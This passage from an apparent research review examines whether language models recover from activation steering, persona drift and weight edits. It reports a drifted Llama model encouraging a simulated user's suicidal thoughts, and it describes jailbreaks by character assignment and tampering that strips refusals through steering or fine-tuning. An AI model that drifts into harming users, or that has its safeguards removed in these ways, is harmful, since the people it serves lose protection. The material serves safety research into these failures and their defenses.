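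Training still raised the overall ESR rate considerably. On their project page, McKenzie and colleagues give rates for this model of 0.4 percent normally, 2.2 percent with the added instruction and 18.3 percent after training. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore recover from steering quite often once it has been trained to restart. The model was not steered during training, and training it under steering might improve the quality of its corrections.

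### Can a model detect the vector itself?

Other experiments show that models can sometimes detect an added vector without inferring it from the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a concept vector and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It made no false reports in 100 trials without a vector. A report counted only if it came before the model mentioned the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

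Some answers failed that condition in a way that resembles ESR. With a vector for amphitheaters injected, Opus 4.1 first denied any injection and wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It then wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported the injection.

The prompt in these trials told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the vector. In the main ESR experiment, nobody asks or warns the model, so internal detection may be equally rare there.

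In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the text as a source of clues. They kept the prompt identical, added a concept vector at one of ten tokens or at none, and scored only the first token of the reply. Averaged over several ways of labeling the tokens, Qwen3-4B chose the right token in 54 percent of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44 percent and Gemma-3-12B in 66 percent. Guessing among the ten would give 10 percent. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance. For each model, the researchers used only the 300 concepts it located best, so typical vectors would probably be harder to locate.

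Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that almost never restarted under steering. A model can evidently have information about a vector without using it to correct an answer.

The information may also be too vague to help much. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54 percent of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32 percent. But when Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three quarters of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it. Such a signal could prompt a restart, but the model would not know which topic to avoid.

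Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could sometimes pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always picked "programming" when that was injected, but it never identified cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that a vector can raise the probability of its own concept even if the model hasn't recognized an injection.

Critics doubt that the reports are about the activations at all. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they injected no vector but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections too, and still could not tell the two cases apart when given "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes small models' yes-or-no detections entirely to a general shift toward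 "yes".

A missing report is weak evidence that the model did not detect the perturbation, because chat training can suppress such reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to early features that respond to the injected vector and switch off later features promoting the answer "no". When they removed the direction associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports from 0 to 7.3 percent. Still, the right prompt does not make every internal state reportable. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behavior and remained readable in its activations, yet hardly any method of asking produced more reports than the controls did.

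For ESR, it matters little whether the model detects an injection in particular or just something unusual, since either could trigger a restart. Whether detection leads to correction matters more, and the best evidence suggests that it does not. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to report injected vectors, and the best model detected 95.5 percent of them with no false reports. But when they steered five of the trained models toward wrong answers to factual questions, all five were easier to mislead than before training. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of the steering rose from 14 to 40 percent.

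Part of this increase comes from how the test counts failures. Strong steering often reduced the untrained models to gibberish, which does not count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 1 percent to 23 percent, even without steering. So detection may not itself make models easier to steer, but it did not protect them.

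A model's restarts are therefore better explained by the model reading its own text than by it detecting the vector internally. Reading the text can trigger a restart without a vector, and it explains why restarts come after a visible error. A direct test of internal detection would prefill on-topic text and keep the steering on. Unsteered on-topic answers never contained a restart, so the vector would have to be the cause of any restart that appeared before the text went wrong.

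### Are larger models harder to steer?

Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models and the only one with a substantial ESR rate, but it also differed from the others in training and in where McKenzie and colleagues steered it. They added the vector at layer 33 of 80, leaving about 47 layers after it. In Llama-3.1-8B they added it at layer 19 of 32, leaving about 13. They chose layer 33 partly because recovery was easier to interpret there, and they suggest that the extra layers may help the model correct the disturbance.

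ESR is also different from being hard to steer. The researchers tuned every vector to damage the first attempt by a similar amount, so Llama-3.3-70B went off topic about as badly as the smaller models before it recovered.

Evidence on steerability is mixed. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering changed behavior less in larger models. They suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Later layers do weaken some added vectors, but this experiment did not measure whether that happened.

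In the Pythia family, by contrast, steering worked better in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in the 160-million-parameter model and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with an average effect about 3.4 times as large. The growth leveled off after 2.8 billion. Steering also still works at the sizes where ESR appeared. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports clearly positive effects for all five models tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models come from different families, so comparing them does not establish a trend with size. Together, these results give little reason to expect steering to stop working just because models get larger.

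### Silent recovery and newer models

The ESR rate excludes answers that drift back to the question with no explicit mention of the change. The smaller models and Llama-3.3-70B may therefore recover more often than their rates suggest.

McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure this with a second judge that rated each answer from 0 to 10 for a shift back toward the topic, with or without a phrase like "wait". A person then rated 40 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores. The answers that the judge had rated 8 or higher averaged 3.3 from the person. The judge's errors included high scores for answers that never left the topic, answers in another language and answers with mild traces of the steered topic throughout. The researchers dropped this measure from their main results, so the rate of silent recovery is unknown. Scoring each sentence separately for relevance to the question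 and to the steered topic would be a better measure, because in a real recovery the first score should rise as the second falls.

The five models all date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Models trained to reason at length would be the most interesting to test, because they often stop to check a result and so might catch a derailed answer more often. They would also restart without any steering, so a researcher would have to subtract that baseline rate, which was zero for the older models.

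## How firmly is a chat model held to its default persona?

Over a whole conversation, a model could return to a character as well as to a task. Post-training, the stage after pretraining, teaches a chat model its default persona. If the model tends to return to this persona, the persona should reappear after something pushes the model away. But it could reappear because the push ended, because the topic changed, or because someone is keeping the model in that persona. Only a return after the push has ended, with nothing else changed, would show that the model recovers by itself.

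### Finding the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona in the activations of three chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and wrote five system prompts (instructions the model receives before the conversation begins) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A separate model labeled each answer as fully, partly or not at all in character.

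For each character, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the answers in which the model played the part, which gave one or two vectors. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most, in descending order. The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

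The model's ordinary answers were only 3 percent of the way in from the second end. On the next nine components they were much closer to the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction that measures how assistant-like an activation is:

Assistant Axis = (average activation for ordinary answers) − (average vector for fully played characters)

This subtraction would give some direction for any set of characters. The direction also roughly matches the first component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer. This match is more informative because the first component was computed from only the characters' vectors.

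Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and described itself as a language model. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character, which worked 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering.

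Part of this structure exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-played answers through the pretrained version of Gemma, the first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the chat model's. The pretrained model therefore already separates these characters in much the same way, though this doesn't make the assistant its default. The researchers also steered two pretrained models toward the assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering led to more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose.

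### Which conversations move a model away?

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. They gave the chat models no system prompt and recorded each model's average position on the axis at every turn. In conversations about coding and writing, the models moved only slightly and stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, they moved much further from the assistant end. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

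A model moved away from its default persona when messages pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experience felt like, disclosed emotional distress or requested a particular literary voice. It stayed near the default when asked for checklists, edits, technical explanations and practical advice. The speed of the change can depend on the model. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that emotional messages could switch Gemma 3 4B into a theatrical mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

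Drift can make harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and a harmless question, then asked something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In one longer conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

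### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers models to the assistant persona. A tether should pull the model back harder the further it moves away, but their data show little sign of this. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the model's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous answer. They infer that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

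If that is right, each message largely sets the persona afresh. An ordinary question would return the model to the assistant persona at once, and a question about consciousness would move it away again. But messages within one conversation resemble each other, so the latest message may predict the model's position only because it is similar to the earlier ones. The position may also reflect tone, not just persona, since a good reply to a grieving person sounds different from a code review. Sending a late message from one conversation as the first message of a new one would show how much the history adds.

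In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on coding sessions. They copied a session at 12 points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favorite programming language was, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. On a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.

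Even a coding history can change how a model presents itself. Lu and colleagues saw steady coding conversations, but the findings are compatible because they measured activations during the coding answers, while Ding and colleagues asked about something else. The change appeared early rather than building up. It also persisted after compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the average shift was −0.03 points.

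The size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the 23 models read a transcript that a Claude model had written. When Ding and colleagues tested one model on 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points, and it was positive according to some of the five judging models and negative according to others. Newer models vary widely, with a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

### Holding the persona in place

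Lu and colleagues also built a way to stop drift, which they call activation capping. At each token, it measures how far the activation h points along the axis v, scaled to length one, and compares this with a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the activation's position on the axis is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2 instead, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the position to 5. Despite its name, the method sets a floor on the position. It doesn't change the activation's components perpendicular to the axis.

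The researchers tried several thresholds and groups of layers. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. They applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the network onward. This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user under capping, Llama recognized the danger and suggested contact with other people.

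Capping includes the feedback that homeostasis requires, since the correction grows as the deviation below the floor increases. But the researchers set the floor and supply the correction, so the persona's stability under capping is not evidence that the model would return to it unaided.

The same applies to constant steering. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a Llama model steered to be more or less eager for a relationship with the user. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. The scores of models given their style in a prompt changed by 3.9 to 4.5 points.

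Reminders hold a persona less firmly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), repeating an assigned persona's description or prompting the model to reflect on it slowed the persona's decline by 22 to 38 percent. Instructions aimed at specific behaviors, given only when the model had drifted past a threshold, slowed the decline by 87 percent. Even with three scheduled repetitions of the full description, the average score fell from 26.3 to 13.2.

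Ding and colleagues got a much stronger result with a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which brought nearly every model close to the top of their scale. However, the exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and several test questions were about preferences, so the models may have been following a new instruction rather than returning to their default. In a separate test of output formats, an exchange that did not mention the persona worked just as well.

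### When the conversation changes

Ordinary questions can return a model to its assistant persona without any reminder. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant end, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it returned to the normal range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

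In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of return on a larger scale. They gave seven models characters such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000 and continued each conversation for over 100 rounds. The models' answers became less like the character's and more like the answers they gave with no character assigned. Their personality scores and refusals of unsafe requests also moved toward that baseline. In-character style and knowledge faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when they interviewed the character.

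The models moved toward their default even though the character's description stayed in the system prompt throughout. This is the best evidence that the default persona attracts a model. But an instruction, like a one-token nudge, can also lose influence as the conversation grows and attention spreads over more text. The model would then approach its default because the instruction had weakened, without any stronger pull toward the default.

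A model playing a character also seems to keep much of the assistant persona and add to it, which would make returning to that persona easier. Danilov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma's activations when it answered as itself, played one of four characters or wrote a story. A latent that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for every character, but rarely in stories. Steering with three early-layer latents could bring back the assistant persona in the middle of a role-play.

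A single neutral turn can be enough for a chat model to drop an assigned persona. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as someone else. Because of a software fault, the agent had received the description of Paul only on the first turn. The earlier conversation was still in the context, including what the agent had said as Paul.

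Fraile Navarro recreated the fault and sent the agent 1 to 15 "heartbeats", followed by a human message. Heartbeats are automatic prompts for an agent to check for anything it needs to do.

| What the agent received | Sessions with signs of a lost persona |
|---|---|
| Description on every turn, then heartbeats | 0 of 20 |
| Description on first turn only, then 1 heartbeat | 10 of 10 |
| Description on first turn only, then 3 to 15 heartbeats | 27 of 30 |
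| Description on first turn only, then a conversation with Paul | 0 of 20 |

Supplying the description again restored the Paul persona in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had just treated Paul as someone else. Without the description, conversation with a human could sustain the persona for a while, but a single heartbeat could end it. More heartbeats did not make the loss more likely, so the persona did not wear away gradually.

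The agent's behavior could also look normal when the persona had not returned. Of 18 agents that had resumed ordinary conversation after the user objected, only one identified itself mainly as Paul, and the rest identified as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description identified mainly as Paul. Claude's training may not have caused the return to Claude, because the software's system prompt was still present and may have supplied that identity.

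A change of context restores behavior less well if the text that caused the problem is still there. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), simulated users pressed seven models to accept wrong answers to two sets of factual questions, then withdrew the pressure. Retractions and instructions to start afresh fully restored the original behavior in two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. The study tested beliefs about facts rather than personas.

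### Do long conversations settle at an equilibrium?

A model might drift for a while and then stop at a stable distance from its starting behavior. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for keeping to the user's goal. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user asked for conflicting changes. The divergence D stayed within bounds, and the researchers fitted a line to its change from turn to turn:

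change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, larger divergences tend to shrink, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, where the expected change is zero. The share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn is 1 + b, the same quantity as φ in the fading equation of Eshraghi and colleagues.

| Model | Reminders | b | Share carried over | Estimated equilibrium |
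|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

These slopes are poor evidence of a restoring force. Successive rolls of a die would also give a slope of −1, because a lower roll usually follows a high one even though nothing pulls the die back. Four of the six slopes are near −1, so each turn's divergence was mostly unrelated to the one before. In the last row, a deviation from 17.6 would grow by 44 percent each turn and alternate between above and below, so the model could not settle at that level.

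Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for two models and raised it for Llama 3.1 70B. They worked more consistently in simulated customer-service conversations, where restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent in three models. The results show that divergence need not grow without limit, but they concern a task and another model's behavior, so they don't show that a model returns to its own persona.

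Other measurements show more carryover. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether a behavior in one answer predicted the same behavior in the next. On one set of risky questions, three open models refused 90 percent of the time after refusing the previous question and 33 percent of the time after answering it. The difference, 0.57, is the share of the effect that carries over from one answer to the next, so about a fifth would remain after three turns. For factual errors, the share was about 0.12.

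The carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions into unrelated topics. Changing the subject may reduce the influence of earlier turns on a model. The difference could also arise because each question in the unshuffled conversations resembled the one before, and similar questions tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory.

Conversations can also settle far from the assistant persona. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for up to 20 turns on 20 topics. Each model settled into its own characteristic style and content, though another partner could draw it toward a different style and content. Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's finding that over 90 percent of open-ended conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 ended in spiritual themes and symbols. These results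 show where conversations tend to end, but nobody pushed the models off course to test whether they would return.

### An assistant made from a pretrained model

If post-training mostly selects a character that the model already knows, it should be possible to select the assistant without post-training. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* reports a test of this. The researcher froze the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model that has not been made into a chatbot, and trained steering vectors to make it predict example conversations better. The best versions added three vectors in each of 36 layers, for a total of about 276,000 numbers, compared with the model's 4 billion weights.

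With the vectors in place, the model answered questions, followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. On 25 simple tasks it came close to the official chat version. It had the most trouble ending its messages. With one of the better sets of vectors, trained on only 1,250 examples, the model usually got through six to eight exchanges before it began to write the user's messages too.

Much of what the assistant requires is therefore probably present in the pretrained weights, which fits what Lu and colleagues found when they steered pretrained models. The experiment can't rule out that post-training adds something, because the test was easy and the vectors were trained on assistant conversations. The pretraining text may also have included many chatbot transcripts.

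The result also suggests how a model could have a default persona without a force that restores it. The vectors push by the same amount at every token, whatever the model is doing. Post-training might build a similar constant push into the weights, which would favor the assistant persona in most contexts but would not get stronger when a conversation moved the model away from it.

### The experiment that is missing

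No published study appears to have briefly perturbed a chat model's persona and then tracked its recovery turn by turn. Chebrolu and colleagues came closest when they switched off empathy steering partway through conversations, but their ratings are too few and too coarse to track any return to the default persona.

Researchers could run a better test with existing tools. They could steer a model away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis during one answer, stop steering, and then send the same prepared messages to that model and an unsteered copy. The gap between the two models' positions on the axis at each turn would show how much of the steering's effect remained. Some conversations would continue with practical questions and others with questions about the model's nature. If the gap closed only after practical questions, the change of context would explain the return. If it closed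 at a similar rate in both kinds of conversation, the model would be returning because the steering had ended.

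## Do models also recover from changes to their weights, and does that help against tampering?

An engineer can build steering into a model's weights so that the steering applies in every conversation. But people often train released models further, and this training could undo the change. A model might also recover in this way from tampering, which means changing its activations or weights to remove its safeguards.

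### Building a steering vector into the weights

Every attention and MLP block ends with a matrix W, which turns the block's internal vector z into the output Wz that the block adds to the residual stream. To strengthen a direction d of length one, an engineer can replace W with

W′ = W + a · d dᵀW

Since dᵀWz is the amount the block writes along d, the new matrix writes 1 + a times as much in that direction and leaves other directions unchanged. For example, if d represents brevity and the original block writes 2 along d for some prompt, the edited block writes 3 when a = 0.5. A related edit weakens a direction.

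This edit can't introduce a behavior from nothing, as an added vector can, because a block whose output along d is 0 still outputs 0 along d afterward. Adding a constant amount along d would require a bias term, and Llama models have none in these places.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to the behavior

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built two kinds of steering into five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One made answers shorter, and the other made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. For the refusal edit in the three Llama models, they used the same strength in every layer. For the refusal edit in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, and the brevity edit in all five models, they searched for a separate strength for each layer that would change answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. No model received both versions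 of the refusal edit, so the study can't show which lasts longer.

The researchers then trained all the weights further, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The researchers used 262,144 answers to general instructions, of which about 260 (0.1 percent) were refusals. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. The RLHF prompts included a similar share of harmful requests, and the scoring model gave harmful answers low scores.

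The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |
| Average | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |

To compare models, Glass and colleagues calculate how much of the edit's effect remains:

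share kept = (original − after training) / (original − edited)

For Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning, this ratio is (97 − 63) / (97 − 8) = 0.38. Across the five models, the refusal edit lost on average 69 percent of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2 percent under RLHF.

The brevity edit was more durable. It cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and the average was 59 after RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, the edited Llama models' answers stayed as short or became shorter. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, and Qwen's grew from 17 tokens to 27, compared with 31 before the edit.

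RLHF may have preserved the edits simply because the training was weaker. It ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024, at a tenth of the learning rate. Glass and colleagues advise against attributing the difference to the training method.

It is also unclear whether the refusals returned because the model was recovering its default or because the new data taught it to refuse. As a control, the researchers gave the unedited models the same supervised fine-tuning, and the average refusal rate rose only from 90 to 94 percent. They conclude that the training reversed the edit's effect rather than raising refusals in general. But four of the five models already refused at least 96 percent of the requests, so their rates could hardly rise. The fifth model, SOLAR, went from 60 to 79 percent, so the data evidently can teach a model to refuse. Repeating the experiment without the 260 refusals would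 show how much of the recovery depends on them.

### The behavior returns but the edit stays

The simplest way for training to restore refusals would be to reverse the edit. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring w, the strength with which the edited matrices write along d:

share restored = (w after training − w after the edit) / (w originally − w after the edit)

The 20 runs averaged 0.4 percent, and none reached 2 percent. After supervised fine-tuning of the refusal edit, the share was 1 percent, although 69 percent of the behavior had returned. Across all runs, the two kinds of recovery were not significantly correlated.

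A second measure, which compared the whole training update with the exact reverse of the edit, showed that training undid at most 0.79 percent of the edit. Training changed the weights along d about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but mostly in a pattern unrelated to the original one.

Fine-tuning changes weights very little, which makes these figures less surprising. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, the update along d was about 2 percent as large as the original weights in that direction. Even if the whole update had gone toward reversing the edit, it could have restored only a few percent of those weights. It is more surprising that such a small change can bring back most of a behavior.

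Glass and colleagues infer that the models came to refuse by another route, but they did not trace it. They measured only the matrices they had edited, so the new route could begin in the attention heads' queries, keys and values. A useful test would be to apply the same steering again after training. If the refusals disappeared again, the models would still be relying on d.

The result resembles self-repair, but it took hundreds of training steps instead of a single run. In a similar but earlier pruning study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez deleted the neurons most closely tied to a concept and retrained the model. It quickly regained its performance, and the concept reappeared in other neurons. Researchers have since studied how earlier training speeds up relearning, and some now force a model to relocate its refusals to protect them.

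### Is there a pull toward pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models generally tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, which it calls elasticity. The argument is based on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens need shorter codes. A token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training on several datasets is like compressing them all with one limited code, which will suit the largest dataset best.

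Suppose a developer adds a small new dataset to a large pretraining set and a much smaller set of alignment examples. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the model's fit to each of the older datasets worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same value for both

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment examples worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

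The proof describes a model trained on all the datasets together, each weighted by its size, but developers train in stages. During later fine-tuning, the pretraining text is no longer in the training data, so it affects the model only through the weights it has already shaped. The proof also assumes a particular frequency distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

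The argument therefore depends more on their experiments. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the loss may have been lower just because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

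Another experiment trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples started safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower. Training on positive and then negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

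*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account. It argues that the training examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger the reversion. If so, a company could protect a model's safeguards during fine-tuning by choosing the training examples carefully.

### Misaligned models rebound too

A fall in safety after training on unsafe answers is what anyone would expect from the data alone. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the effect of new data, which they call the driving force, from a rebound force that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

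rebound = −p · n₁ + (1 − p) · n₂

Here p is the probability that the model gives a safe answer. The terms n₁ and n₂ are larger when the wording of its safe and unsafe answers, respectively, varies less. If both are 0.2, the rebound is −0.16 at p = 0.9, zero at p = 0.5, and +0.16 at p = 0.1.

In this version, the rebound force can push an unsafe model toward safety or a safe model away from it. The force grows with the deviation, as homeostasis would require, but its resting level depends on how varied the answers are and need not match the pretrained model's behavior. It acts only during training. If the new data match what the model already writes, the driving force cancels the rebound force and the model does not change.

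Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained to answer safely quickly lost that behavior when trained on unsafe answers, and they returned to about the same baseline no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave lost most of that behavior within a few steps of training on harmless data. Both results can be explained without assuming that models have a special tendency toward unsafe behavior.

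The theory also predicts that safety training lasts longer when its wording is varied. Models trained on a fixed refusal template did lose their safety faster than models trained on diverse answers, even when the later data was general instructions unrelated to safety. But the researchers had used the same set of instructions to prepare the models before the safety training, so the later data may have led them back to their earlier state. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that models return without opposing data.

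In a third stage, Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage's training on models whose scores had returned to the baseline. The longer the first stage had been, the faster these models relearned the behavior. Simple elasticity doesn't explain this, because the models behaved alike before the third stage. Similarly, a misaligned model that seems cured after harmless training can become misaligned again within a few training steps. Passing a behavioral test therefore doesn't show that later training has removed a change from the weights.

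Huang and colleagues present their theory as a refinement of elasticity. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data, so it may not describe how a large developer trains a model.

### Can recovery protect a model?

Some evidence suggests that models can withstand crude tampering. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that disabling 50 neurons broke a model's standard refusal wording, but that its warnings about harm, which the paper traces to pretraining, survived the loss of 500. A warning is weaker than a refusal, but it still discourages harm. The return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' models also shows that later training can partly restore safeguards that someone has removed.

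This works as a defense only if someone trains the tampered model on suitable data, and a person who deliberately removed the safeguards has no reason to do so. Recovery during an answer is not a substitute, because ESR occurred in under 4 percent of steered answers even in the model that showed it most. Activation capping runs alongside the model, so anyone with the weights can leave it out.

Recovery can also remove protection. For example, a customer's fine-tuning might weaken refusals that a developer strengthened before release. Glass and colleagues did not test a protective edit, but their brevity edit disappeared in SOLAR even though little in the training data opposed it. If models do tend to return to their pretraining behavior, this would undermine safety training in particular, because models learn most of their refusals after pretraining.

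Fine-tuning on harmless data can also cause this kind of damage. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they complied, and found that such fine-tuning could raise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score to 0.35. Glass and colleagues' unedited models, by contrast, kept refusing after ordinary training. Two differences in method may explain this: Glass and colleagues' data included some refusals, and Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that did the most harm. Whether a model keeps refusing seems to depend more on the content of the data and the strength of the training than on any fixed default.

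### Spreading refusal over more components

Natural redundancy gives refusals little protection. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that several features contribute to refusals, but suppressing just one sharply increased harmful answers in all four models tested. The other features did not take over the way backup heads do in the names task. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in two small models. But when a prompt told the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not capture the behavior. So a model can have other ways to refuse that it doesn't use when the usual one fails.

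Coalson and Hong deliberately train models to have such backups. They repeatedly disable the features that a model relies on for refusals and train it to refuse without them. Across six attacks that use only prompts, the resulting models gave harmful answers an average of 1.6 percent of the time. These attacks do not change the weights, so this result provides little evidence about resistance to tampering.

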